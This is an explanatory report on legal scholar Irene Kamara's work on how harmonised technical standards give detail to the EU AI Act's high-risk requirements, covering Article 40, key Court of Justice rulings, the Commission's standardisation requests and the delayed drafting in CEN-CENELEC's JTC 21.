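# Irene Kamara on harmonised standards and the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI

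## Kamara's work on standards and the AI Act's high-risk rules

Irene Kamara is a legal scholar at Tilburg University in the Netherlands who studies the role of technical standards in European Union law. When the EU regulates a product, its legislation usually sets goals, such as safety or security against attack, and leaves private bodies to write standards detailing how manufacturers can meet them. Kamara studies how much these standards end up deciding and who has a say in them. She worked on these questions first in data protection and then in cybersecurity. They now also arise for artificial intelligence, because the EU's AI Act of 2024 sets broad requirements for the AI systems it treats as high-risk and leaves much of the detail to standards.

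Kamara's overall position is that standards bring useful expertise and good practice into regulation but should be used cautiously in law, as she told an audience at the University of Luxembourg in *Harmonised Standards & Empirically Informed Regulation* (Kamara, 2025). She argues that market players develop standards for market players, and that the expertise behind them is "far from neutral". She therefore calls for a thorough review of their quality and of whose interests were represented in the drafting.

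### Goals in the law, detail in the standard

EU lawyers call this model of product law the New Legislative Framework. *Policy strategies for value-based technology standards* traces it to 1985 and to concern about member states using technical rules to keep out each other's goods. For example, EU toy law requires that toys for children under three, and their parts, be too large to swallow or inhale, but gives no measurements. A European standard sets the size with a small test cylinder. A part that comes loose fails if it fits entirely inside the cylinder.

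The procedure is much the same for any product under the framework. The legislature writes the goals, called essential requirements, into a law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks standards bodies to draft specifications to support that law, and the resulting European standards are called harmonised standards. A manufacturer who follows one can benefit from a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

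The provider of a high-risk AI system must also ensure that it passes a conformity assessment before it goes on sale. The provider is the person or body that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. *An Open Knowledge Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements* (2024) describes the two forms of assessment, which are certification by the provider itself and certification by a notified body, an outside organisation officially recognised for the task. The Act determines which form applies to each kind of system.

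Providers do not have to use the standards. Under the draft Act, as *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes it, a provider that does not use them must explain how else its system meets the requirements. How attractive that option is depends on how clear the requirements are without a standard to interpret them.

### Which systems are high-risk, and what the Act asks of them

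The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, which it defines as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. It bans a few practices, imposes transparency duties on some other systems and leaves most alone. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* treats the high-risk tier, just below the banned practices, as the core of the Act.

Under the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, an AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first applies when the system is a safety component of a product that EU product law already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift, or is itself such a product, and that law requires an outside assessment. The second applies when the system is used in one of the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, which include biometrics, education, recruitment, credit scoring, policing, migration and the courts. The Commission can amend this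 list. A system used in one of these areas is exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but a system that profiles people cannot be exempt.

High-risk systems must then meet seven sets of requirements:

- **Article 9, risk management:** the provider must look for foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, and reduce them.
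- **Article 10, data:** the data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and the provider must examine them for bias.
- **Article 11, technical documentation:** the provider must write up, before sale, how the system complies, and keep the file current.
- **Article 12, record-keeping:** the system must be able to log events automatically over its lifetime.
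- **Article 13, transparency:** the organisations that use the system must receive instructions and be able to interpret its output.
- **Article 14, human oversight:** the design must allow people to oversee the system effectively while it is in use.
- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** the system must reach an appropriate level of all three and perform consistently.

Article 9 serves partly to address risks that remain after a provider has met the other requirements. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), an analysis of the draft, points out that the legislature expected some risk to remain even then, so the provider has to judge whether it is acceptable.

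Compared with the toy cylinder, these articles contain very little that anyone could measure. Article 15 gives no accuracy figure, and Article 10 doesn't specify how representative data must be, or for whom. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) argued that essential requirements are often not realistically suitable for direct application, so standardisation was "arguably where the real rule-making" would occur. That was a forecast about a draft, but the adopted Act kept the same design, and later work on companies gives the forecast some support. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and Helsing, about the coming standards. They call harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the Act.

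The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of 2026, has since changed some of the Act's deadlines. *brAInfood*, from the Flemish Knowledge Centre Data & Society, sets out the changes for organisations that have to plan around them.

### What counts as a standard, and who writes it

EU law uses the word "standard" more narrowly than everyday speech, where it can mean any benchmark. Regulation 1025/2012, which governs European standardisation, defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised standardisation body has adopted for repeated or continuous application and "with which compliance is not compulsory". A technical specification is a document that prescribes technical requirements for a product, process, service or system. These requirements can concern quality, performance, safety, health, interoperability or the environment.

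Kamara draws several practical features from this definition. Only certain bodies can adopt a standard in the legal sense. Compliance is voluntary and not enforced, though she treats its voluntary character as an open question because European courts have found that some standards bind in practice. Standards are also under copyright, and readers normally pay for them, which is unusual for documents that help people work out their legal obligations.

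EU law recognises CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation), CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical engineering) and ETSI (the European Telecommunications Standards Institute) as the European standardisation organisations. All three are private non-profit bodies, not EU agencies. The European Commission names all three as developers of harmonised standards, but JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is mainly responsible for drafting those for the AI Act. Its experts come from industry, academia and wider society, and they apply through their national standards bodies.

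Kamara distinguishes standards made by committees of this kind from those that emerge from the market and those that a standards body co-develops with a public regulator. The distinction matters to her because the standards body's power over the content differs in each case.

### From personal data to AI

Kamara practised as an attorney in Athens before she turned to research, and she came to standards through privacy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not prescribe particular technologies but endorses certification and technical standards as aids to compliance. In *Co-regulation in EU personal data protection*, Kamara (2017) examined one case, the Commission's "mandate" for standards on privacy by design, the principle that engineers should build privacy protection into a system from the start. In the title, she describes such standards as co-regulation, a mixture of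 public and private rule-making.

Kamara broadened this inquiry in her 2021 doctoral thesis, *Data Protection Standardisation*, for a joint degree from Tilburg and the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB). She concludes, with qualifications, that standards can help protect a fundamental right by supplementing legislation. The GDPR requires organisations to take technical and organisational measures appropriate to the risk, and standards can specify what those measures are. She groups the uses of standards by whether they serve those who must comply with the law, those whom it protects, or those who apply it.

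Kamara discusses the limits of standards as much as their uses. One limit is that standards are voluntary. A standard can give internet users a way to signal that they do not want websites to track them, but the signal only expresses a wish unless law or technology makes websites respect it. Another limit is that standards address things such as products and systems, while data protection law addresses the processing of personal data, so a standard may regulate only peripheral components of what the law covers. Kamara also sees a danger when a standard becomes mandatory in practice, because a private body may then come to exercise public power.

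Kamara's later book, *Standardizing Personal Data Protection* (2025), puts more weight on procedure. It treats standardisation as a partly autonomous private order that interacts with public law, and draws comparisons with US privacy law. Its main claim is that transparency, representation and access to the texts of standards limit how far standards can suitably complement public law, especially law that protects fundamental rights. The argument is about personal data, but it applies at least in part to the AI Act, because Article 9 requires providers to manage risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. For example, a provider of recruitment software has to consider discrimination, a risk that standards for lifts did not have to cover.

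Kamara has worked with the standards bodies she criticises, and she argues for conditions on their role in EU law, not for an end to it. From 2020 to 2024 she sat on the cybersecurity and privacy committee of NEN, the Dutch standards body. She has carried out studies on standards and certification for the Commission's justice department, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency; her Tilburg University profile dates the work for ENISA from 2017 to 2024. NEN nominated her for CEN-CENELEC's *Standards+Innovation Awards 2021* (2021), where she won the individual researcher category. According to VUB, the annual prize goes to a person who brings research results into standardisation. Her publisher describes her as the first legal scholar to receive it.

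Kamara's work on cybersecurity brought her closer to the AI Act, because the EU was then preparing the Cyber Resilience Act, which has the same structure. That act sets essential cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, from smart doorbells to software, and relies on harmonised standards to specify them in detail. *European cybersecurity standardisation* (2024) examines whether the European standardisation system is fit for that role. Kamara argues that standards can become a building block of cyber resilience only if their development is inclusive and open, which requires CEN, CENELEC and ETSI to work jointly towards the same goal. She reasons that cyber resilience demands cooperation, and that standardisation is moving into matters of societal interest and fundamental rights, where technical agreement among manufacturers is no longer enough.

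The article's subtitle contains the phrase "two solitudes", and the organisation of the work illustrates the problem. CEN and CENELEC handle cybersecurity in a joint committee, JTC 13, while ETSI has its own technical committee. In February 2025 the Commission sent all three organisations its request for Cyber Resilience Act standards, and they accepted. Accepting it obliges them to deliver, but a shared request does not by itself make the process inclusive.

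Kanevskaia (2024) replied in the same journal. *The Commission strikes back* discusses Kamara's article alongside a paper by Marta Cantero Gamito on the draft AI Act, and examines what the Commission was doing about the legitimacy of the standardisation system. Kanevskaia argues that the Commission invokes concerns about ETSI's procedures to gain regulatory authority over technology, and that this could damage both the EU's standing as a global technology actor and the legitimacy of European standardisation. A 2022 amendment to Regulation 1025/2012, which reserves the key votes on Commission-requested standards for representatives of national standards bodies, fits her description. She disagrees with the Commission's remedy more than with Kamara's diagnosis. Her reply still raises a difficulty for anyone who wants standardisation to be more open, because the public authority best placed to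 force the change has its own interests.

In her Luxembourg lecture of autumn 2025, Kamara returned to cybersecurity and asked more broadly whether standardisation can give regulation a better basis in evidence. She began from Cass Sunstein's demand that regulations have "strong empirical foundations" and from a distinction between political know-how, scientific and technical analysis, and practical experience in a profession. Standards committees are a plausible source of the last two. According to the abstract published by Tilburg University (2025), standardisation offers flexible, evidence-based solutions but raises problems of democratic oversight, institutional balance and stakeholder participation.

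In her slides, Kamara warns that when standards take on legal functions without the usual legal safeguards, courts may not review them, and the standards organisation is not liable if a poor standard leads to a defective product. She notes that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC advertise to policymakers that their standards "already have the buy-in of a wide range of stakeholders", but asks whether all the relevant actors are in fact represented. She also points to a case before the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, about how the Commission oversees the drafting of the AI standards.

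That case is where the lecture addresses the AI Act most directly. Elsewhere, the Act appears as one of several digital laws that rely on standards, and AI providers as an example of those who must comply. But Kamara thinks the Ombudsman's questions are relevant to standardisation requests under all of these laws, which suggests that she sees a problem common to them. In May 2025 she had also sat on the jury for Gornet's *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), a Paris doctoral thesis on the European approach to AI regulation.

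Kamara's main text on the Act is *Standards, certificates, registration* (2026), chapter 21 of *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), a commentary Hart Publishing released in May 2026. The chapter covers Articles 40, 41 and 44 to 49, which deal with harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules the Commission may adopt when suitable standards are missing), and the certificates, declarations, markings and registration involved in bringing a system to market. No open copy or preview of the chapter appears to exist. Other contributors to the commentary cover the requirements of Articles 9 to 15.

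## How Article 40 gives standards legal force

A standard gains legal effect under the AI Act only after a procedure that the Commission starts and finishes, with private bodies drafting the standard in between. In her Luxembourg lecture, Kamara described the steps for EU standards in general, using the Cyber Resilience Act as her example. The AI Act uses the same procedure, and its Article 40 attaches legal consequences to the result.

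### From the request to the Official Journal

The Commission starts by issuing a standardisation request, which sets a deadline and requirements for the standards' content. Under Article 40, the Commission must issue requests that cover all the high-risk requirements, and must consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented, and other stakeholders while preparing them. It must also specify that the standards must be clear and consistent with those for products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices.

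CEN, CENELEC and ETSI may accept or refuse the Commission's standardisation request. Acceptance binds them, and the Commission must ask them for evidence of their "best efforts" to meet its objectives. Under EU law, only national standards bodies may vote on accepting a request and on adopting, revising or withdrawing the resulting standard. The Commission has no vote, but its officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers. The Commission says this is partly to identify quality problems early.

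Once the standards bodies have adopted a text, the Commission assesses it. Kamara describes this as a check against the original request, but for AI standards the Commission promises a broader, substantive review of whether the standard is compatible with the Act. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The reference identifies the standard but does not reproduce its text. The presumption of conformity arises only after this publication, so a provider who follows a finished standard before then gets no presumption from it.

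Member states and the European Parliament can object to a harmonised standard under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, before or after its reference is published. The objector must explain in detail why the standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it aims to cover. The Commission then consults a committee or sectoral experts and decides whether to publish the reference, publish it with a restriction or refuse to publish it. If the reference has already been published, the Commission can maintain, restrict or withdraw it. Companies, campaign groups and individuals cannot object themselves and have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so.

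### What the presumption covers

Under Article 40(1), a system that conforms to all or part of a cited standard is presumed to conform to the Act's requirements only "to the extent that those standards cover" them.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and follows a cited standard that covers data governance but not human oversight. Authorities must presume that the software meets the data requirements of Article 10. If a market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products on the market, suspects that the training data under-represent older applicants, it has to prove the breach. The presumption does not cover human oversight under Article 14, so the company must show by other means, mainly its technical documentation, that recruiters can oversee the software effectively.

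Gaps can also occur within a single article. If a standard explained how to examine data for bias but not how to check whether the data are representative, the presumption would cover only the first point. Each cited AI standard will carry an annex that maps its clauses to the Act's requirements, so that readers can see these limits. Kamara gives a reason to expect gaps wherever the EU relies on international standards. Their developers do not write them to cover the requirements of EU laws such as the Cyber Resilience Act, so the terminology and scope differ and some obligations have no matching clause.

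The presumption also depends on the system actually meeting the standard. De Cooman (2025), in *La légitimité de la standardisation de l'équité par le Règlement (UE)*, a lecture on fairness and AI standards, considers a provider who certifies that its system complies when it does not. An authority will discover this only if it evaluates the system, and it needs sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk before evaluating it. The shift in the burden of proof therefore matters most where authorities have little information of their own.

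### When standards are missing or a provider ignores them

Article 41 gives the Commission a fallback. It may write common specifications itself if it has requested a harmonised standard and one of these conditions holds:

- none of the standards bodies accepted the request;
- they did not deliver by the deadline;
- the standards do not comply with the request;
- the standards insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns.

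In addition, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a harmonised standard covering the requirements in question, and the Commission must not expect to publish one within a reasonable period. The Act's recitals call common specifications an "exceptional fall back solution". The condition about fundamental rights is notable because, as De Cooman points out, Regulation 1025/2012 does not mention them.

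Common specifications create the same presumption as harmonised standards, but a provider who departs from them must justify that its own solution meets the requirements to at least an equivalent level. *Omnibus packages*, by KAN, a German body concerned with occupational safety in standardisation, reports proposals to let the Commission adopt common specifications under more of the EU's product laws.

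For most systems in the sensitive areas of Annex III, standards affect what a provider has to prove but not who carries out the conformity assessment. The CV-screening company assesses its own system whether or not it follows a standard. For biometric systems, Article 43 lets a provider who has applied harmonised standards or common specifications choose between assessing the system itself and going to a notified body. The provider must go to a notified body if it has not applied them, has applied a harmonised standard only in part, or has no applicable standard or specification to follow. A maker of facial recognition software therefore has a strong commercial reason to follow a standard, because it can then avoid the cost and delay of an outside assessment.

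This arrangement assumes that compliance with a good standard can replace an independent check. How much is lost without that check depends on how thorough it would have been. De Cooman argues that certification mainly verifies that the required documents are in place. He cites breast implants that a German notified body certified even though the manufacturer had used industrial silicone instead of the medical grade that EU law required. About 400,000 women worldwide received them.

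### Are the standards really voluntary?

De Cooman answers that harmonised standards are voluntary in theory, but providers apply them in practice because of the presumption. Kamara put the question to her audience in Luxembourg and approached it through four rulings of the Court of Justice. None of them concerns AI, and only two concern harmonised standards, so the relevance of each depends on how closely its facts resemble the situation under the AI Act.

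Her example of a standard that was mandatory in practice comes from *Fra.bo* (C-171/11), decided in 2012. Fra.bo made copper pipe fittings and wanted to sell them in Germany. It applied for a certificate from DVGW, a private German association that wrote standards and certified products against them. During the application, DVGW added a 3,000-hour test to the relevant standard. Fra.bo submitted results from a laboratory that DVGW had not accredited, and DVGW rejected them and refused the certificate. DVGW argued that, as a private association, it did not have to follow the rules on free movement of goods.

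The Court disagreed, although the German state neither financed DVGW nor had decisive influence over its work. German law treated DVGW-certified products as compliant. Manufacturers could also seek approval through expert reports, but that route was costly and had no formal procedure, so it was of little use to them. Without the certificate, a company could hardly sell its fittings. DVGW therefore held "the power to regulate the entry into the German market".

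The ruling is good evidence that a presumption of compliance can make a voluntary standard compulsory in practice. But DVGW both wrote the standard and controlled the only practical certificate, whereas CEN and CENELEC do not certify AI systems. A provider of CV-screening software can also assess its own system without using a standard. The parallel is closer for biometric systems, where a provider who ignores the standards needs an outside assessment, though that assessment has a formal procedure. *Fra.bo* would be more relevant if notified bodies were so scarce or expensive that few providers could use them.

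In *James Elliott* (C-613/14, 2016), one company had supplied another with construction material containing more sulphur than a harmonised standard allowed, and the floors of a building were damaged. The Court first held that it could interpret the standard, even though a private organisation had written it, because the standard "forms part of EU law". Its provisions determined whether a product benefited from the presumption, and its legal effects depended on the Commission publishing the reference. The Court also called the standard a "necessary implementation measure" that the Commission had initiated, managed and monitored.

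This reasoning carries over well to the AI Act, because Article 40 links standards, publication and the presumption of conformity in the same way. But Article 40 does not make the standards compulsory. The Court even held that the standard did not bind the national court in the contract dispute, either on how to establish whether the material conformed to the contract or on when it had to conform. By analogy, if an employer sued a software supplier for breaking a contractual promise to meet an AI standard, the court could accept evidence other than the tests in that standard.

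The tobacco case *Stichting Rookpreventie* (C-160/20) concerned standards that EU law makes mandatory. EU law caps the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that cigarettes may emit, and requires laboratories to measure them by methods from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking argued that the ISO method takes too little account of smokers covering part of the filter. In 2022 the Court held that a mandatory reference in EU legislation can make such standards binding on the public, but only if the EU has published them in the Official Journal, which it had not done for the ISO standards.

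Kamara's slides summarise this as binding effect through publication, but a later ruling shows that publication is not the only way a standard can become binding on someone. After the 2022 judgment, a Rotterdam court decided that the ISO methods could not be enforced against the foundation, and the case returned to the Court of Justice of the EU on appeal. In April 2026 the Court held that the foundation could not insist on another method, because it had in fact had access to the official ISO text (*Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes*, 2026).

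Neither tobacco judgment makes AI standards compulsory. The tobacco directive allows only the ISO methods, while the AI Act lets providers meet its requirements in other ways. The closer link to AI is the Court's 2026 condition that people must have general, effective, free and non-discriminatory access to the standards.

### Who may read the standards

*Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P) concerned access to harmonised standards. In 2018 two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards on toy safety. EU law gives citizens a right to documents that the institutions hold, with an exception for commercial interests, including intellectual property. The Commission refused the request under that exception, and the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts involved, upheld the refusal in 2021.

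On appeal, the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision in March 2024. *The European harmonised technical standards on the safety of toys* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2024) reports that the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure because the standards' legal effects made them part of EU law. Kamara notes a further step in the reasoning, that someone who wants to challenge the presumption of conformity needs to read the standard behind it. According to her summary, the Court accepted that compliance with harmonised standards is not generally mandatory but found that it was "manifestly" mandatory for the standards in question. That finding supports her doubts about whether harmonised standards are voluntary, although it does not automatically extend to all of them.

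The judgment did not abolish copyright in standards. Euronews (2024) reported that CEN and CENELEC said harmonised standards were still under copyright, which can limit how people reproduce a text they obtain, while lawyers for the two organisations that brought the case predicted "a full reset of the European Standardisation System". After the 2026 tobacco judgment, CEN and CENELEC (2026) again noted that the Court had not ruled on whether copyright exists. Standards can be free to read and still under copyright, but someone then has to replace the income from sales. In the tobacco case the Court placed that cost on the EU, at least where EU legislation imposes obligations by referring to international standards.

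In response to the toy judgment, the Commission decided on 27 September 2024 to grant access to international standards belonging to ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. Both organisations asked the General Court to annul that decision in Case T-631/24 (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 6 December 2024*, 2025). They argue that no overriding public interest justifies disclosing their standards, that the Commission failed to consult them, and that it deprived them of intellectual property without fair and timely compensation.

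T-631/24 was pending when Kamara spoke in November 2025, and no ruling appears to have been published by early December 2026. The tobacco judgment probably weakens the argument about public interest, because the Court required free access to ISO's own standards, but it may help the argument about compensation. ISO and IEC can still point out that the tobacco directive made their methods compulsory, which is not true of every standard the Commission wants to disclose. The outcome matters for the AI Act because CEN and CENELEC can adopt international standards in full as European ones. If ISO and IEC won, providers and the people affected by their systems might have to keep paying to read parts of the AI standards.

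Legislation may settle the question first. In March, the Commission's head of standards policy told a hearing held by the EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and civil society groups that one aim of reform was to implement the Court's rulings (EESC, 2026). In October the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026) lists access to harmonised standards and uncertainty about their legal status among the problems behind the proposal. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the proposal would also cut the average time for making a standard from six years to four and allow companies to use interim outputs to support conformity. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it.

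### Legal effect without matching safeguards

Kamara uses the legal scholar Harm Schepel's term "juridification" to describe how standards acquire legal functions. She warns that judicial review and liability do not follow when standards acquire these functions. The four rulings and the Commission's assessment make it possible to test that warning.

Her slide on judicial review is too categorical if read literally, because *James Elliott* allows national courts to ask the Court of Justice what a harmonised standard means. But interpretation gives the Court only limited control. De Cooman explains that the Court cannot annul a standard, because it can annul only acts of EU bodies, and CEN and CENELEC are private. He argues that the Court could at most examine whether the Commission made a mistake in publishing the standard's reference. Someone who believes that a data standard permits discriminatory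 CV-screening therefore has no direct way to have the standard itself struck down.

De Cooman regards this as a constitutional weakness. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court allowed an authority to delegate clearly defined executive powers if it could review their use. In a later case about ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, the Court accepted that some discretion could be delegated too, provided that courts could review how the body used it. De Cooman concludes that AI standards fail both conditions, because they are subject to neither prior control nor later judicial scrutiny.

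His point about prior control seems overstated. The Commission defines the content it wants, observes the drafting and can refuse to publish the reference, and member states and the Parliament can object. If the Commission carries out the substantive review it has promised, a seriously deficient standard should not gain the presumption. Authorities can also rebut the presumption for an individual system, although the standard then stays in place for everyone else. The weakness is that the Commission, which ordered the standards and needs them to be ready, is also the main check on them. Outsiders can judge its work only if they can see it, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, calls for more openness.

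Kamara's point about liability holds up better in this comparison. None of the four rulings makes a standards body pay for harm caused by a poor standard. *James Elliott* was a dispute between a buyer and a supplier, and *Fra.bo* made a private body answerable for keeping a product off the market rather than for letting a harmful one on. The Commission's assessment may prevent some bad standards, but it gives an injured person no claim against the organisation that wrote one. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a system that complied with a standard would have to seek compensation from the employer or the provider, and the provider could cite the standard in its defence.

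## The Commission's request and the work of JTC 21

On 22 May 2023, about a year before the EU adopted the AI Act, the Commission sent CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request for high-risk AI, M/593, with a deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 it replaced this with an amended request, M/613, and a deadline of 31 August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines. By early December 2026, only one of the requested standards appears to have reached the Official Journal.

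### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which contains the text of M/613, covers the same ten subjects as the first request but updates the details to match the final Act. Eight subjects correspond to requirements for the AI system itself: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The other two are conformity assessment and the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers, meaning the internal procedures a company uses to control how it develops, tests and monitors its systems. Technical documentation has no standard of its own, so CEN and CENELEC must cover it in the others, mainly the one on quality management.

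The Commission wants specifications detailed enough to ensure compliance, with test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. CEN and CENELEC may build on international standards only if these are compatible with the Act's purpose and definitions.

The standards must help eliminate or minimise risks to fundamental rights that arise from a system's design and development. CEN and CENELEC must gather expertise in fundamental rights and data protection. Every three months, they must report how they have ensured that the drafts conform to fundamental rights law and how they have enabled small companies and societal groups to participate effectively. The Commission also considers it important for public authorities to take part at every stage, partly to avoid objections once the standards are finished.

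These are mostly duties to make an effort and report on it. M/613 sets no minimum share for any group and does not require CEN and CENELEC to publish who drafts the standards. The reports could inform the review Kamara wants of which interests are represented, but outsiders could use them only if they were published.

The Commission addressed neither request to ETSI. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says in its investigation *Bias baked in* that the EU reportedly thought US and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand in ETSI. In M/613, the Commission still tells CEN and CENELEC to take ETSI's work into account where appropriate, notably on cybersecurity and testing, and to try to cooperate with it. That is weaker than the joint request for the Cyber Resilience Act. Kamara's argument for joint work was about that law, but it seems equally relevant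 to the cybersecurity standard for AI.

### Who drafts and who votes

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation, describes the work of its five working groups:

- **Working Group 1, strategic advice:** it hosts task groups on inclusiveness and on consistency between the standards.
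- **Working Group 2, operational aspects:** it drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.
- **Working Group 3, engineering aspects:** it works on datasets, bias and ways to evaluate computer vision and language systems.
- **Working Group 4, foundational and societal aspects:** it drafts a "trustworthiness framework" that includes transparency and human oversight.
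- **Working Group 5, cybersecurity:** it drafts the cybersecurity specifications.

About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025.

Within the working groups, experts speak for themselves or their employers and try to reach consensus. Voting takes place in the full committee, where each national delegation presents a position agreed by a "mirror committee" in its own country. Four EU-funded organisations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers also take part but have no vote. They are known as Annex III organisations, after the annex to Regulation 1025/2012 that defines them. To change a draft, they must persuade the other experts or national committees.

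These organisations do have some influence over the work. In its reply to the Ombudsman's inquiry, the European Commission notes that Small Business Standards leads Working Group 2 and that ETUC leads the inclusiveness task group. ANEC, the consumer organisation, has experts in every working group, while the environmental organisation mostly monitors the work.

### Missed deadlines and later application dates

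CEN and CENELEC told the Commission in September 2024 that the work was significantly delayed. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together. In April CEN and CENELEC said publicly that the work would run into 2026 (Kroet, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, Euronews). The Commission still set the August 2025 deadline in June, only ten weeks ahead.

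At the Copenhagen meeting, Commission representatives blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. Corporate Europe Observatory describes another cause, a dispute over whether to use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, to meet the Act's quality management requirement. According to the group, US technology companies pushed to use the standard, and the dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. The Commission later ruled the standard unsuitable for that purpose. Some of the group's interviewees suspected large companies of deliberately slowing JTC 21 to keep standard-setting at international level. This suspicion is unconfirmed, and a shortage of experts could explain much of the delay.

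The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures at a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, aiming to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes these measures. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments. Each draft would still go to public enquiry, when stakeholders outside the committee can comment. If the enquiry went well, CEN and CENELEC could skip the formal vote that normally follows.

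CEN-CENELEC defend the measures as temporary and say they consulted the Annex III organisations. They argue that the open enquiry preserves transparency and inclusiveness. But when they skip the vote, they will deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard, so a consumer group could point out a serious gap and the text would still go into use unchanged. The Commission's plan to assess each requested draft before the enquiry should catch some of these gaps, but it does not give the group any more say.

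The first of the requested drafts to reach public enquiry was prEN 18286, on quality management. ("EN" means a European standard and "prEN" a draft of one.) The enquiry closed on 22 January 2026.

By then the Commission had proposed to postpone the high-risk rules. Its Digital Omnibus proposal of 19 November 2025 would have linked their start to the availability of standards and other support. The EU adopted the amending law on 29 May 2026 as Regulation 2026/1744. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the resulting dates:

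- **2 December 2027** for systems used in the sensitive areas of Annex III, such as CV-screening software;
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices.

The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The Omnibus cites the missing standards as one reason for the delay. According to the Knowledge Centre Data & Society, it also exempts AI in machinery from the Act's high-risk requirements, so makers of such machines need to follow only their sector's safety rules.

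### One standard in the Official Journal

CEN and CENELEC had published the quality management standard, EN 18286:2026, by July 2026. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced on 19 October that the standard's reference had appeared in the Official Journal. Two days later, European Parliament Research listed the other requested standards as still in development, and no other references appear to have been published by early December.

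Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg, shows the main documents as they stood in July. They correspond to the ten subjects roughly as follows:

| Subject requested | Provision of the AI Act | Main JTC 21 document |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Article 9 | prEN 18228 |
| Data | Article 10 | prEN 18284 on datasets, prEN 18283 on bias |
| Logging | Article 12 | prEN 18229-1 |
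| Transparency | Article 13 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Human oversight | Article 14 | prEN 18229-3 |
| Accuracy | Article 15 | prEN 18281, for computer vision |
| Robustness | Article 15 | No separate draft listed |
| Cybersecurity | Article 15 | prEN 18282 |
| Quality management | Article 17 | EN 18286:2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Article 43 | prEN 18285 |

The plan was still changing at a late stage. In December 2025, ETUC described a trustworthiness standard in two parts, the second covering accuracy and robustness. By the following July, the standard had three parts, and none covered accuracy or robustness.

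JTC 21's work is less advanced than Portail Qualité's count of 18 published documents could suggest. Several are technical reports, and one is a standard on what professional AI ethicists should know. EN 18286 concerns how a provider runs its organisation. A company selling CV-screening software can use it to set up internal procedures, but still has no harmonised standard for checking its training data for bias or designing human oversight.

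Most of the standards will almost certainly miss the target of late 2026. M/613 expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it. The new application dates leave room for this, but providers need time to apply a standard after it appears, so the postponement helps them less if drafting takes longer.

### Who is represented?

Kamara's view that market players write standards for market players concerns standardisation in general. It is difficult to test on JTC 21 because CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members.

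Corporate Europe Observatory tried to compile a list of JTC 21's participants in late 2024, mainly by searching LinkedIn for people who said they were involved or were named by others. It found 143 people. Corporations had 54 representatives and consultancies 24, together 55 per cent of the total. Another 23 people came from universities and think tanks (16 per cent) and 13 from civil society (9 per cent). Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for US companies, including four for Microsoft and four for IBM.

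The 55 per cent figure is a rough estimate. The list is incomplete, since the Commission spoke of more than 200 experts at the time, and the group could not confirm every person's membership. The group sees no reason to assume a bias in who reports their own involvement, but this is debatable because consultants have a commercial reason to advertise such work and other experts may not.

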